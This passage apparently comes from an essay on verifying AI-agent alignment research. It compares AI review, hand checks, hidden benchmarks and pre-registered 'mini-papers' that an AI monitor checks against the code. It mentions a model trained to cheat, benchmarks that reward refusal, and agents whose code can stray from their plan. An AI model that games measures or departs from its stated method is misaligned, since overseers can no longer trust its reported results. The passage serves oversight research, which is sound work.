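Another reply is that AI review is cheap enough to apply to everything. Gao and Xiao's process cost less than $100 per paper, which is little compared with the harm of a wrong safety decision. But in the shadow evaluations, the agents received plenty of criticism and used it poorly. AI review would help more if a serious objection to a definition stopped the project until someone resolved it.

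The third reply is that humans err too. People built the benchmarks that reward refusal, and human teams missed most of the known errors in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. Automated research could therefore contain many errors and still be an improvement. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same problem, but their argument depends on agents' errors being harder to find. The shadow evaluations don't settle this, because the graders did not score human papers alongside the agents' work.

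### Review without an answer key

Several of the checks from earlier sections still work when nobody knows the right answer, and researchers have already used some of them in alignment work.

| Check | Example in alignment research | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the measure on a model expected to score high | The model trained to cheat, in Højmark and colleagues | Cases unlike the trained one |
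| Keep one measure hidden from the agent | The unseen benchmarks in Chen and colleagues | A flaw that both measures share |
| Read raw cases by hand | About 25 examples and 25 responses per benchmark in Chen and colleagues | Rare faults |
| Write down the method before seeing results | The agents' "mini-papers" in Chen and colleagues | A wrong definition that everyone accepts |
| Have AI models review the work | The shadow evaluations | Errors that the reviewers share with the agent |

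The hand check comes closest to directly testing construct validity. Chen and colleagues read the responses to make sure that a benchmark produced the behaviour in question and not just confusion about the task. But a random sample of 25 examples has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of missing a fault that affects 5% of examples.

Their mini-papers work like a pre-analysis plan. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code. The agent could not change the description after seeing the result. This check would catch code that strays from its plan, as in the clinical study of eye disease, but it did not cover the benchmarks themselves.

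AI reviewers need access to the code to be of much use. The plan for *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an evaluation of research by autonomous agents, required reviewers from at least two other model families, which should reduce shared errors. But those reviewers saw only the papers, not the code, data or records, and nobody compared their scores with human decisions.

The simplest check is to report the range of possible results when some runs are missing, as in the deception example. This requires only arithmetic and an accurate count of unfinished runs. The five-step human review procedure should also work without an answer key, though it is untested as a whole.

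Other methods are still proposals for this purpose. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training agents on research tasks that people can check, in the hope that good judgement carries over to tasks that people can't check. They also discuss scalable oversight, which includes splitting a hard judgement into parts that people can assess. They note that existing versions have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share errors. Chen and colleagues suggest a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. AI would then help write the measures as well as improve the scores, so people would need to check the measures before any agent began to optimise for them.
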